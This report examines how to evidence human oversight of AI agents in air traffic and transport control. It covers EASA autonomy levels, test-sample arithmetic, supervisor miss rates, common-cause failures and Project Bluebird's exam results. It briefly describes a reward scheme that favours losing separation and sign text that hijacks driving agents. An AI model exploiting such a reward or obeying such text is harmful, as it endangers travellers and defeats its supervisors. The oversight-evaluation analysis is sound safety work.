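# Human oversight of agentic AI in transport and aviation control: judging the evidence

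## What AI agents do in transport control, and what the human supervisor is for

An air traffic controller watches a block of airspace, called a sector, works out where the aircraft in it are heading, and tells crews to climb, descend or turn so that no two come closer than the minimum separation, commonly 5 nautical miles sideways or 1,000 feet vertically for cruising traffic. Car drivers, train dispatchers and ships' officers also watch a moving situation and act before it turns dangerous. Software has long helped with parts of this work, but agentic AI goes further. The term covers any AI system that repeatedly observes, decides and acts towards a goal, instead of giving one answer to one question.

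The usual assurance about such systems is that a person oversees them. Human oversight means assigning a person to watch an AI system and stop, correct or replace its actions. In September 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control, launched an $875 million push to make the airspace more efficient. *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) describes the push and its critics' objections. Days before the launch, *Duffy* (Ryan, 2026) reported a promise by Sean Duffy, the US transportation secretary, that AI would enter the airspace gradually and remain under human oversight. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that Don Beyer, a Virginia congressman sceptical of a new AI tool at Washington-area airports, said a conversation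 with the head of the FAA had eased some of his worries. These assurances may well be sincere, but backing them requires measuring how often the system errs and how often the person watching catches the error in time.

### How an agent works

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in engineering, describes the common design as a loop of four steps: observe, reason, act and update. In air traffic control, an agent might read the position, height, speed and flight plan of every aircraft in the sector. It would then project the tracks forward, find that two aircraft will pass 3 nautical miles apart at the same height, and compare ways to prevent that. Next, it would instruct one of them to turn ten degrees right. Finally, it would record the instruction, check the next radar data to see whether the aircraft is turning,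 and start again.

The loop makes supervising an agent harder than checking a single answer. Al-Refai and colleagues point out that errors can build up from one round to the next and some actions have irreversible effects. A supervisor therefore has to judge a stream of actions, each dependent on the ones before it, while the traffic keeps moving.

Engineers build the reasoning step in different ways. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) counts expert systems and search and optimisation methods as AI, alongside machine learning. It is useful for a supervisor or reviewer to distinguish three kinds of agent.

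**Rule-based and optimising agents.** A rule-based agent follows instructions that people wrote. Hawk, a prototype from the British research programme Project Bluebird, works through a decision tree that its developers built from interviews with experts. One set of rules keeps aircraft safe, and another shortens their routes. An optimising agent searches for the plan with the best score. Falcon, a second Bluebird prototype, treats each flight as a series of waypoints and heights and adjusts them with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries variations, keeps the better ones and repeats. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes both prototypes. A reviewer can at least read the rules or the scoring formula, although the rules in a long list can combine in ways that the people who wrote them did not foresee.

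Reinforcement learning lets an agent practise in a simulator. Each action earns a positive or negative reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters to raise the total. Nobody writes down the resulting behaviour, so a reviewer has to infer it from tests. A poorly chosen reward can also favour unsafe behaviour. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each aircraft that leaves the sector on time and loses 100 points for each loss of separation. Training will then favour a strategy that gets 101 more aircraft out on time but causes one more loss of separation, because it scores higher than the safer alternative.

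*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines **an agent built on a language model** as the model plus a "harness", the ordinary code that builds the prompts, calls outside tools, stores the state of the task and runs the loop without a person prompting each step. Such an agent can explain its plan in plain English, which may help a supervisor. But Al-Refai and colleagues warn that a plausible explanation can hide a wrong assumption, and that few developers test whether explanations improve an operator's decisions.

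How far each kind has got depends on the form of transport. In air traffic control, Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no system in operation anywhere automated the controller's decisions, despite more than five decades of research. Existing tools predict flight paths and flag conflicts. The closest to an exception is ARGOS, a prototype built on hand-written heuristics for the Maastricht centre (MUAC), which handles upper airspace over part of north-west Europe. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* contrasts it with the centre's current aids, which only detect conflicts. MUAC's slide deck, *ARGOS*, plans to automate separation fully in simple traffic and to support the controller's decisions in complex traffic. It also sets a margin of 5 nautical miles now, 6 for a point one minute ahead and 8 for a point eight minutes ahead, presumably because predictions get worse further ahead.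 Reinforcement learning remains a research topic in air traffic control; *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) cites several such agents, one of them from Bluebird. Language-model agents are newer still, and their results come from simulations and transcripts.

Cockpits have used conventional software for autopilot and automatic landing for decades. Dubois, in *Daily Memo*, reported that progress towards more ambitious cockpit automation has been slowing in Europe, while control centres may automate further in the coming decades. Cars have gone furthest with learned software, since driverless services already carry passengers on public roads. Researchers are also testing driving agents that combine vision and language, and Al-Refai and colleagues describe attacks in which text on a physical sign hijacks such an agent. Driverless metro lines such as Copenhagen's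 have run for years on closed tracks with conventional rule-based train control. Ship autopilots hold a course, and researchers are using both optimisation and reinforcement learning to develop collision avoidance, mostly in simulation.

### Where the person stands

A supervisor is "in the loop" if each of the agent's actions waits for their approval, and "on the loop" if the agent acts without waiting but the supervisor can intervene. When a supervisor on the loop does nothing, the agent's action goes ahead.

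The value of the second arrangement depends on how much time the supervisor has to act. Two airliners flying towards each other at 450 knots each close at 900 knots, or 15 nautical miles a minute. If an agent turns one into the path of the other when they are 20 miles apart, they lose separation one minute later. Within that minute the controller has to notice the error, work out a remedy and transmit it, and the crew has to respond. Carvell and colleagues explain that British trainee controllers learn to guard against this by giving instructions that will keep aircraft separated even if no further instruction follows. An agent that does the same gives its supervisor far more time to intervene than one that relies on issuing another instruction later. There is even less time on the road, where driving decisions unfold in milliseconds and nobody could approve them one by one. Remote staff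 of driverless car services therefore provide remote assistance, which means helping a vehicle that still does its own driving.

The human supervisor does more than catch errors. In the *Automation roadmap* from the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for air traffic research, the controller decides which aircraft the automation should guide and overrides it when she knows something about the operation that the system does not. The supervisor also carries responsibility. Under Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, the end user stays accountable for the operation for as long as he or she keeps full oversight. But a controller may be answerable for an instruction that she had no realistic chance of stopping, and in that case her presence determines who is to blame without making the flight any safer.

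### EASA's levels

EASA classifies AI systems in aviation by how authority is divided between the system and its user. The table combines the sub-levels in the 2024 concept paper with Level 0 from a later description by EASA (2026), written for a conference of aviation authorities. The last column shows the same example at each level, with two airliners converging at the same height.

| Level | Who decides | Who acts | What the person must do | Two converging airliners |
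|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | No decision at stake | Nobody | Nothing; the user does not deal with the system | Software sorts recorded radar tracks and counts how often such pairs came close |
| 1A: augmentation | Person | Person | Judge the information and decide what to do | The system warns that the two will pass 3 miles apart |
| 1B: assistance | Person, with options from the system | Person | Choose or reject an option, then carry it out | The system suggests two turns and a climb; the controller picks one and radios it |
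| 2A: cooperation | Person, or the system under the person's direction | System | Keep full authority: be able to check every decision and stop every action | The controller picks the turn; the system sends it to the aircraft |
| 2B: collaboration | Person and system share decisions | System, alongside the person | Watch actively, and be able to intervene in every action | The system chooses and sends the turn while the controller watches |
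| 3A: safeguarded automation | System | System | Respond to alerts, and override where safety requires it | The system separates all traffic in the sector; a remote supervisor steps in when an alert sounds |
| 3B: non-supervised automation | System | System | Nothing; no person takes part | The system separates the traffic with nobody watching |

EASA's examples come mostly from cockpits and drones. An automatic landing that the pilot can break off is Level 2A. A virtual co-pilot that talks with the human pilot and reallocates tasks in flight is Level 2B. Level 3A covers an operator who watches a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. A trial in the European research project JARVIS gives an air traffic example of Level 1B. According to Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*, eight licensed controllers, each with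 more than ten years' experience, separated simulated traffic over three days. They worked with a conflict detector alone, with the detector plus advice from an AI trained on real controllers' decisions, and with the detector plus advice based on expert judgement. The organisers considered it too early to give results.

Level 2B is clearly on the loop, but Level 2A can be either in or on the loop, because EASA requires that the user be able to check every decision, which is a weaker condition than requiring approval before every action. The supervisor's role changes most between 2B, where she is supposed to watch throughout, and 3A, where she acts on an alert. At 3A she may never learn of an error that triggers no alert, so any test of the supervisor has to cover the alerting system as well.

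The scheme's levels can mislead. A system's level is fixed and reflects the most the system can do, even if operators usually run it with less freedom. The numbers do not carry over to other scales. The SESAR roadmap, for example, has a "safeguarder" at its level 4, where the system runs autonomously under human supervision and suggests handing tasks back when it risks leaving its design limits. The 2024 paper classifies only systems that contain machine learning, so a purely rule-based agent such as Hawk would have no level, whatever its authority. The draft that EASA (2026) released for comment in June extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3. Formal rules are still in preparation.

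### Three kinds of evidence

A level describes the authority that a design gives to a person. Whether the person can use that authority is a separate matter, and EASA told the 2026 conference that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, partly because operators may trust a system too much or too little. A claim of safe, supervised automation rests on three kinds of evidence:

- Capability evidence consists of results showing that a system can do the task.
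- Safety evidence consists of results showing that its dangerous failures are rare enough, and contained well enough, across the conditions in which it will work.
- Oversight evidence consists of results showing that the assigned person notices the system's errors and corrects them in time.

Suppose an agent resolves 990 of 1,000 simulated conflicts between aircraft. This is good evidence of capability, but it does not establish safety, because ten pairs of aircraft lost separation and the simulation may have left out thunderstorms, radio failures and crews who mishear. If no controller monitored the agent during the trial, the result also provides no evidence about oversight, since a supervisor might have caught all ten failures or none of them.

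Measured results show the same gap between capability and safety. Al-Refai and colleagues cite an evaluation in which general-purpose AI agents completed 24.3% of their tasks, but only 15.0% without violating the stated safety policies. More than a third of the completed tasks therefore involved a violation. They also cite a benchmark for drone agents on which the best models scored at least 0.95 for both mission success and compliance with flight rules, but robustness fell by 30 to 40% on a poor network connection. These safety results apply to the conditions tested, and they don't measure what a human supervisor would have noticed.

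An experiment with language models suggests why a supervisor could find errors hard to notice. Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, had nine models play the controller, replying to a real pilot's transmissions from a flight around San Francisco Bay. Across 540 simulated conversations, the models reliably reproduced the form of controller speech but fell short on its content. In one exchange, the controller should have ended radar service and passed the pilot to Hayward on a new frequency, but a model working from its own earlier replies answered "Roger". It replied correctly when the researchers replaced those earlier replies with the real controller's words. The strongest models tested, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, have since had successors, so the scores are a poor guide to what is possible now. This type of error still deserves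 attention because "Roger" is a normal reply, and a supervisor would have to be following the flight closely to realise that an instruction was missing. The experiment did not test whether supervisors would notice.

Al-Refai and colleagues looked for such gaps in four fields: power systems; autonomous vehicles, robotics and drones; high-performance computing; and communication networks. They report that all four have inadequate human-agent oversight, lack standardised, trust-oriented evaluation, offer weak safety guarantees under unusual or hostile conditions, and make little use of formal verification and run-time monitoring. They conclude that task competence is no longer enough evidence that a system can be trusted with consequential decisions, and they want developers to report task success, how often agents act unsafely and how people override them.

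The survey supports its finding on evaluation better than its finding on oversight. It documents, field by field, that developers measure task completion or resistance to a single kind of attack. Oversight appears in the opening list of recurring gaps, but not among the four shared failure modes at the end. The most direct support for the oversight finding comes from the chapter on power systems, where most application papers included no studies of whether an agent's explanations help human operators. The survey does not cover air traffic control, which may do somewhat better because its researchers are used to putting licensed controllers in simulators, as the JARVIS trial did. That experience is a reason to expect that researchers can gather evidence on oversight there, but they still have to gather it.

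This evidence eventually has to support a decision. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Certification is a regulator's formal finding that a product, organisation or person meets the rules. If a safety case relies on a supervisor to remove most of an agent's errors, it must include the share she removes and the amount of testing that supports that figure.

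## Working out how much evidence a safety claim needs

How much testing a safety claim needs depends mainly on how rare the failure has to be. The best-known target in passenger aviation is that any single type of system failure that could cause a fatal accident should occur less than once per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour).

### Where the targets come from

The figure came from accident records. According to a summary by the training firm Sassofia (2024), aircraft had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, and failures of the aircraft's own systems accounted for about a tenth of these. It seemed reasonable to require new designs to do no worse, which gave a limit of one accident per ten million flight hours for all systems together. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that if a typical large aircraft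 has about 100 failure conditions that could kill, each can be allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion flight hours.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate what the target would mean for a fleet. A thousand aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of suffering at least one such failure. That figure covers only one of many critical systems, so the target is less extravagant than it looks. They also quote 10⁻¹² per hour for a safety-critical processor on urban trains. Road targets are looser. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an example.

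An hourly failure rate suits a system that is always in control, such as an agent directing traffic. Littlewood and Strigini suggest using the probability of failure on demand for a safety system that acts only when something else has gone wrong, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. The agent's supervisor resembles the emergency shutdown, so the natural measure for her is a miss rate, the share of the agent's unsafe actions that she fails to correct in time.

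### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails at a constant average rate of r per hour, and its failures are independent of one another. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−rn). A tester who has just watched n clean hours wants to know how large r could be before such a record became surprising. Setting the limit at 5% gives:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

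If a system runs for n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n per hour. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A thousand failure-free hours support a claim of no more than one failure per 333 hours. Supporting a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the same figure, three billion failure-free runs, for software that runs on request.

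The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean record this long would occur at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on how likely the system was to be safe before the test.

Each failure during the test increases the number of trials needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on evaluating reinforcement-learning agents, calculates that supporting a failure rate of 5% or less at 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. At 95% confidence, a single failure raises the 3 in the rule of three to about 4.7.

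### Why testing alone cannot reach the strictest targets

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) used a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission, ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years.

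The two NASA researchers then asked whether developers could fix bugs as they appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Later bugs take longer to find because those that cause frequent failures appear early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total test time grew almost twelvefold while mean time to failure grew less than fourfold.

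Littlewood and Strigini also state the problem without a confidence level. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees t hours without a failure should give even odds that the next t hours will also be failure-free. This observer must therefore see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds that the next billion will be failure-free.

Simulation can run faster than real time, which saves more time for systems that receive inputs less often. Butler and Finelli assumed that each test input takes a tenth of a second. At that rate, a flight-control computer that handles ten inputs a second needs the full 1.14 million years of testing, a system with one input a minute needs 1,900 years, and a system with one input an hour needs 32. An air traffic agent that issues an instruction about every minute would benefit a good deal, provided the simulator reproduces the rare conditions in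 which the agent fails. Tests that include the human supervisor still have to run in real time, because she can't be sped up.

Aircraft nevertheless fly with critical software. Littlewood and Strigini quote the avionics software standard of the time, which stated that no available method could estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence. Regulators instead assess how rigorously the developer worked, using grades called design assurance levels. Littlewood and Strigini accept that this is good practice but deny that it demonstrates a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. They prefer to design the wider system so that safety doesn't depend on such a low rate, and they cite British nuclear guidelines that ruled out claims of better than one failure in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. Putting a human supervisor over an agent is a design of this kind.

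Road deaths are rare enough per mile to cause the same problem. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, estimated that driverless cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. That would have taken the fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years. The study's lowest figures follow from the rule of three. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, and dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles that the cars would have to drive without a death. Waymo had driven about 20 million miles by 2020 and has driven far more since.

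### What earlier evidence can add

These calculations use no information about the car except how far it has driven. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object that manufacturers would not put a car on the road without good reasons to think it safe, and that those reasons should be part of the assessment. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor supplies two main numbers: the engineering goal ε, which is the failure rate the developers aimed for, and θ, the assessor's confidence before road testing that the car meets that goal.

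Infinitely many detailed beliefs are consistent with those two numbers, and the method adopts the one that gives the claim the least support. When the road test is free of failures, the most sceptical belief is that the car either fails at exactly the rate ε, with probability θ, or fails at a rate just above the claimed bound p, with probability 1 − θ. A car just above the bound is the unsafe car that testing is least likely to expose. Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence C after n clean miles:

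C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Solving for n gives, to a close approximation:

n ≈ ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human fatality rate, ε a hundred times lower and C at 95%. An assessor who starts 90% confident that the car meets its goal needs 69 million fatality-free miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure, while one who starts 10% confident needs 476 million. The two approaches give the same figure when prior confidence is close to 50%.

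Even with this saving, applying the formula to aviation's 10⁻⁹ per hour, with an engineering goal of 10⁻¹¹ and 90% prior confidence, gives about 755 million hours of testing, or 86,000 years. An assessor who begins 95% confident needs no testing to claim 95% confidence, so a reviewer should then focus on the basis for that prior confidence. The method also cannot support any bound tighter than the engineering goal, however long the clean record. Once people have died, it requires much more evidence than Kalra and Paddock's approach. With 43 deaths on record, claiming a rate 20% better than human drivers takes about 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion under their approach. One of the method's developers, quoted in a 2025 mailing-list discussion called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, acknowledged that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on the assessor's prior confidence.

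Zhao and colleagues suggest gaining that confidence from simple safety monitors, which engineers can verify by conventional means even when the driving software is learned. Mathematical proof can help in a similar way. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* considers a program proved correct for all but a small share w of the inputs it will meet, so that testers have to sample only the remainder. If w is one in a million, a 10⁻⁹ target requires a failure rate of one in a thousand within the remainder, and about 3,000 runs there without a failure would support it. This calculation requires knowing w, which depends on how often inputs not covered by the proof occur in service.

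### Adding the supervisor

With a person watching, the rate that matters is the rate of unsafe actions that nobody corrects:

uncorrected unsafe actions per hour = agent's unsafe actions per hour × miss rate

In an example with invented figures, an agent issues one unsafe instruction per 1,000 hours and a controller misses 10% of them, so one gets through per 10,000 hours.

Testers can measure a supervisor's miss rate with a seeded-error test, in which they insert known errors into the agent's behaviour and count how many the supervisor catches. The sample size follows from the same reasoning as the rule of three. If the true miss rate is m, the supervisor catches n errors in a row with probability (1 − m)ⁿ, and testers need this probability to be no more than 5%. For a miss rate of 1%, 0.99ⁿ first drops below 0.05 at n = 299. Kaur gives the same number for supporting a harm rate of 1% in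 AI safety tests. Waiting for the agent to make 299 errors on its own would take about 299,000 hours.

| Claimed catch rate | Seeded errors needed, no misses | Seeded errors needed, one miss | Unsafe instructions that get through in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 1 per 10,000 hours |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 1 per 20,000 hours |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 1 per 100,000 hours |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 1 per million hours |

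All the sample sizes are for 95% confidence. Testers have to fix the number of errors in advance, because a tester who plans to use 299, sees a miss and continues to 473 gives the supervisor two chances to pass.

Measuring the two factors separately takes much less testing. In the example, 3,000 clean hours would be enough to support the agent's error rate, and 29 seeded errors would be enough to support the supervisor's miss rate. Testing the pair together would take 30,000 clean hours. Measuring them separately does lower confidence in the combined claim slightly, to 90%, because each bound has up to a 5% risk of being wrong.

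Supervision alone still cannot make an ordinary agent a 10⁻⁹ system. If the agent gives one unsafe instruction per 1,000 hours, its supervisors could miss only one in a million of them, and supporting that miss rate would take about 3 million seeded errors. Most unsafe instructions do not end in a crash, since the crew may query them or an onboard collision-avoidance system may step in. A safety case can count those barriers too, but each needs its own evidence.

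The sample sizes are also valid only if the seeded errors are independent and resemble the agent's real ones. Kaur similarly requires AI safety tests to have enough trials, inputs that represent actual use, and results that carry over to cases outside the test. Showing 299 errors to one controller provides plenty of evidence about her performance but little about her colleagues'. Showing ten each to 30 controllers is better, but a controller who misses one type of error will probably miss others like it, so these trials provide somewhat less evidence than 299 independent ones.

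A supervisor could reach a perfect catch rate by stopping everything the agent does, so testers must also count needless interventions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies an automatic monitor that, like a supervisor, either lets a driving manoeuvre go ahead or intervenes. Suppose the monitor makes one mistake after a long run of correct decisions. An assessor who knows only this can calculate how many more correct decisions would restore her confidence. If she learns that the mistake was a miss, and her only prior limit is on how rare mistakes of both types together can be, no number of correct decisions will restore it. As far as her evidence shows, an acceptable monitor might almost never miss, in which case a miss marks this one as unacceptable. She can regain confidence only with evidence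 of how rare each type of mistake can realistically get. A log that lumps misses and false alarms together can therefore make a system look safer than a detailed log would.

After an intervention in real operation, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so assessors have to reconstruct the alternative by simulation. Seeded errors largely avoid this problem because the testers know the right answer beforehand.

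### When the agent and the supervisor fail together

Multiplying the agent's error rate by the supervisor's miss rate gives the exact rate of uncaught errors if the miss rate refers to the errors the agent makes in service. The result is wrong when testers measure the miss rate on other errors, and the most dangerous case is when the agent and the supervisor depend on the same bad data. For example, an aircraft's transponder might report a height 1,000 feet too high. The agent then clears another aircraft to cross at what looks like a safe distance below. The controller's display shows the same false height, so the instruction looks correct to her too.

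Continuing the invented example, suppose a tenth of the agent's unsafe instructions come from bad data that the controller also relies on, and she misses all of these but only 5% of the rest. Her overall miss rate is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%, so one unsafe instruction gets through about every 6,900 hours. A test that planted only errors she could see would give a miss rate of 5% and an estimate of one every 20,000 hours. If training enabled her to catch every error she could see, one unsafe instruction would still get through every 10,000 hours.

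Software engineers met this problem when they tried to build reliable systems from several unreliable programs that vote on each answer. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the input is probably a hard one and the next version is more likely to fail too. The same presumably holds for an agent and a controller facing a thunderstorm or an unusual emergency. A second barrier is still worth having, since Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, report clear evidence that diverse versions bring some gain over a single one.

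Ordinary testing will rarely reveal the dependence. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once per 100,000 hours. If they were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure were once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and anyone who then assumed independence would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of a thousand. Reviewers have to look for shared causes directly, by tracing which sensors, maps and messages feed both the agent and the supervisor's display. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its current guidance on aircraft systems, also includes common-cause failures among the things to consider when assessing probabilities. Seeded-error tests can include corrupted data that reaches both the agent and the supervisor, and giving the supervisor a separate source of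 information makes such errors easier to catch.

### What an update does to earlier test hours

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. A developer who retrains an agent or replaces its underlying model has a new system with no operating hours of its own. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and that the damage has no upper limit.

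Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of a car's driving record still counts after an update. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million clean miles needed to claim human-level safety, and then receives an update. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, the old miles count in full. If she is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the original needed. It can need more because the assessor started with 90% confidence that the original car met a demanding goal, but for the update she has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than its predecessor. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

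An update also affects the supervisor's miss rate. The new version may make fewer errors but different ones, perhaps more plausible and harder to spot. The miss rate measured on the old version's errors may then be too low, so testers need a new set of seeded errors based on how the new version fails.

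## Testing the agent against the standard set for human controllers

Trainee controllers at NATS, the company that runs most of Britain's air traffic control, spend five months on a first course and must pass practical exams in a simulator. Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has tested AI agents with the same exams. The results are the most direct published comparison of an air traffic agent with a professional standard, and show why a clean record in a short test is weak evidence of safety.

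### Turning a training course into an exam for machines

Researchers who automate air traffic control usually simplify the job until their chosen technique fits it. Carvell and colleagues see this as a major reason so little of the work has reached real control rooms. Their alternative, Machine Basic Training, adapts the Area Basic course that all new NATS trainees take. UK regulations set the course's requirements. Trainees work through about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, with staff playing the pilots. Instructors grade them on six competencies: safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors.

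In 15 workshops over a year, the researchers worked out with controllers and instructors which parts of the course a machine should attempt. They kept 39 objectives that instructors can judge from practical work, such as identifying separation problems and allowing for an aircraft's performance when instructing it. They dropped communication and human factors, which left four graded competencies. Safety means keeping aircraft apart. Controlling means turning, climbing and descending aircraft accurately and in good time. Planning means anticipating how the traffic will develop, and coordination means delivering each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed point and height.

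Developers can run the practice exercises as often as they like, but the exam exercises are hidden from them, as they are from trainees. An exam consists of three 30-minute runs. An instructor watches each run, marks every competency on a four-point scale from "Not Achieved" to "Fully Achieved", and writes a report to justify the marks. A certified assessor then considers the reports together and judges each competency Satisfactory or Unsatisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. A small, isolated slip is unlikely to fail a candidate, but a repeated flaw may well. A candidate must be Satisfactory in every competency to pass.

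Such verdicts are only useful if instructors agree. Carvell and colleagues replayed 19 half-hour runs, some by human trainees and some by agents, and had at least seven instructors score each one independently. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.64. If seven instructors marked at random, W would average about 0.14. The instructors were as consistent about the agents as about the trainees, so unfamiliar machine behaviour does not seem to have confused them. With a W of 0.64, instructors could still disagree about any one run, which is a good reason to have an assessor weigh three written reports instead of adding up marks.

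### How faithful the simulator is

The exams run in BluebirdDT, a digital twin, meaning a simulation built from a real system's data and checked against it. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes how it models the high-level airspace of the London Area Control Centre, using records of more than 20 million flights. Its simulated aircraft vary in speed and climb rate as real ones do. In a comparison with a week of real traffic, its average error in the descent rate of Boeing 737-800s was 566 feet a minute, against 1,009 for the industry's usual model. Even the smaller error, if it persisted, would use up half the vertical separation minimum in under a minute, so an agent needs to allow for error in its predictions.

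For the exams, the twin imitates the training college's simulator. The researchers fed it the instructions from trainees' logged runs and compared the resulting flight paths with the originals. Across the three exam exercises, errors averaged 0.17 to 0.26 nautical miles sideways and 10 to 37 feet vertically. Instructors had advised that errors below 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet, half the separation minimum, were unlikely to change which aircraft came into conflict. In the three exercises, 100%, 97.9% and 92.1% of aircraft stayed within those limits, and the researchers checked the rest by hand to make sure no conflict had appeared or vanished.

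These figures support the claim that the agents sat the same exam as the trainees. But they compare one simulator with another, so they don't show how closely either resembles real traffic. Human trainees go on to further training and supervised work with live aircraft, where any habits that suit only the simulator should become apparent. NATS has enough confidence in the technology to use it in assessing people. NATS (2026) reports that BLADE, a platform derived from Bluebird, helped to assess trainee controllers in autumn 2025.

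### What Hawk and Falcon achieved

By January 2026 the project had developed five mature agents, including some that use reinforcement learning, but it has published exam grades for only two, the rule-based Hawk and the optimising Falcon. Both took the exam in January 2025, and Hawk took it again that August after its developers revised its rules.

| Agent and exam date | Coordination | Planning | Controlling | Safety |
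|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory |

The developers used the instructors' reports to decide what to fix. In January, three of Hawk's aircraft failed to reach their agreed exit heights, one by enough to involve two sectors above. The developers gave exit heights a higher priority, and in August every aircraft left as agreed. They also made Hawk identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, which raised its planning grade. Falcon had passed coordination at the first attempt because its optimiser treats the exit conditions as a constraint that every plan must meet. It did worse on controlling because it tends to choose highly optimised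 paths over the orderly, repeatable ones that instructors teach.

Pepper and colleagues describe the revised Hawk as close to a passing grade. It failed only one competency, but that competency is the main reason for having controllers.

*Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers, gives another explanation for the January failures. Richard Cannon of NATS said the developers had to limit how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. He blamed processing power, not the agent's method. He did not name the agent, but Falcon seems likelier, since Hawk plans only one instruction ahead. Faster code may well help, but a controller can't use a good plan that arrives too late, so speed is part of the capability under test. Hawk's improvement in August followed changes to its rules.

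### Why the agents failed Safety without losing separation

Neither Falcon nor Hawk lost separation in any exercise, but the assessor noted several situations in which Falcon had not ensured safety. For Hawk, the assessor listed one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. Ensuring separation means giving instructions that stay safe without a follow-up, as the trainees do, and allowing for changing winds and slow crews. Both agents had relied on their predictions being correct.

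Suppose an aircraft at 30,000 feet needs to climb to 34,000 while another crosses its path at 32,000. The two will come within 5 nautical miles of each other in two minutes. An agent calculates that at 2,000 feet a minute the first aircraft will reach 33,000 feet, safely above the other, in 90 seconds, and tells it to climb. Most of the time this works. But if the crew start 20 seconds late and the aircraft climbs at only 1,500 feet a minute, it takes 140 seconds to reach 33,000 feet, and the two lose separation. A careful controller would clear the aircraft to 31,000 feet and allow the rest of the climb once the other had passed. If the radio then failed, the aircraft would level off 1,000 feet below the crossing traffic.

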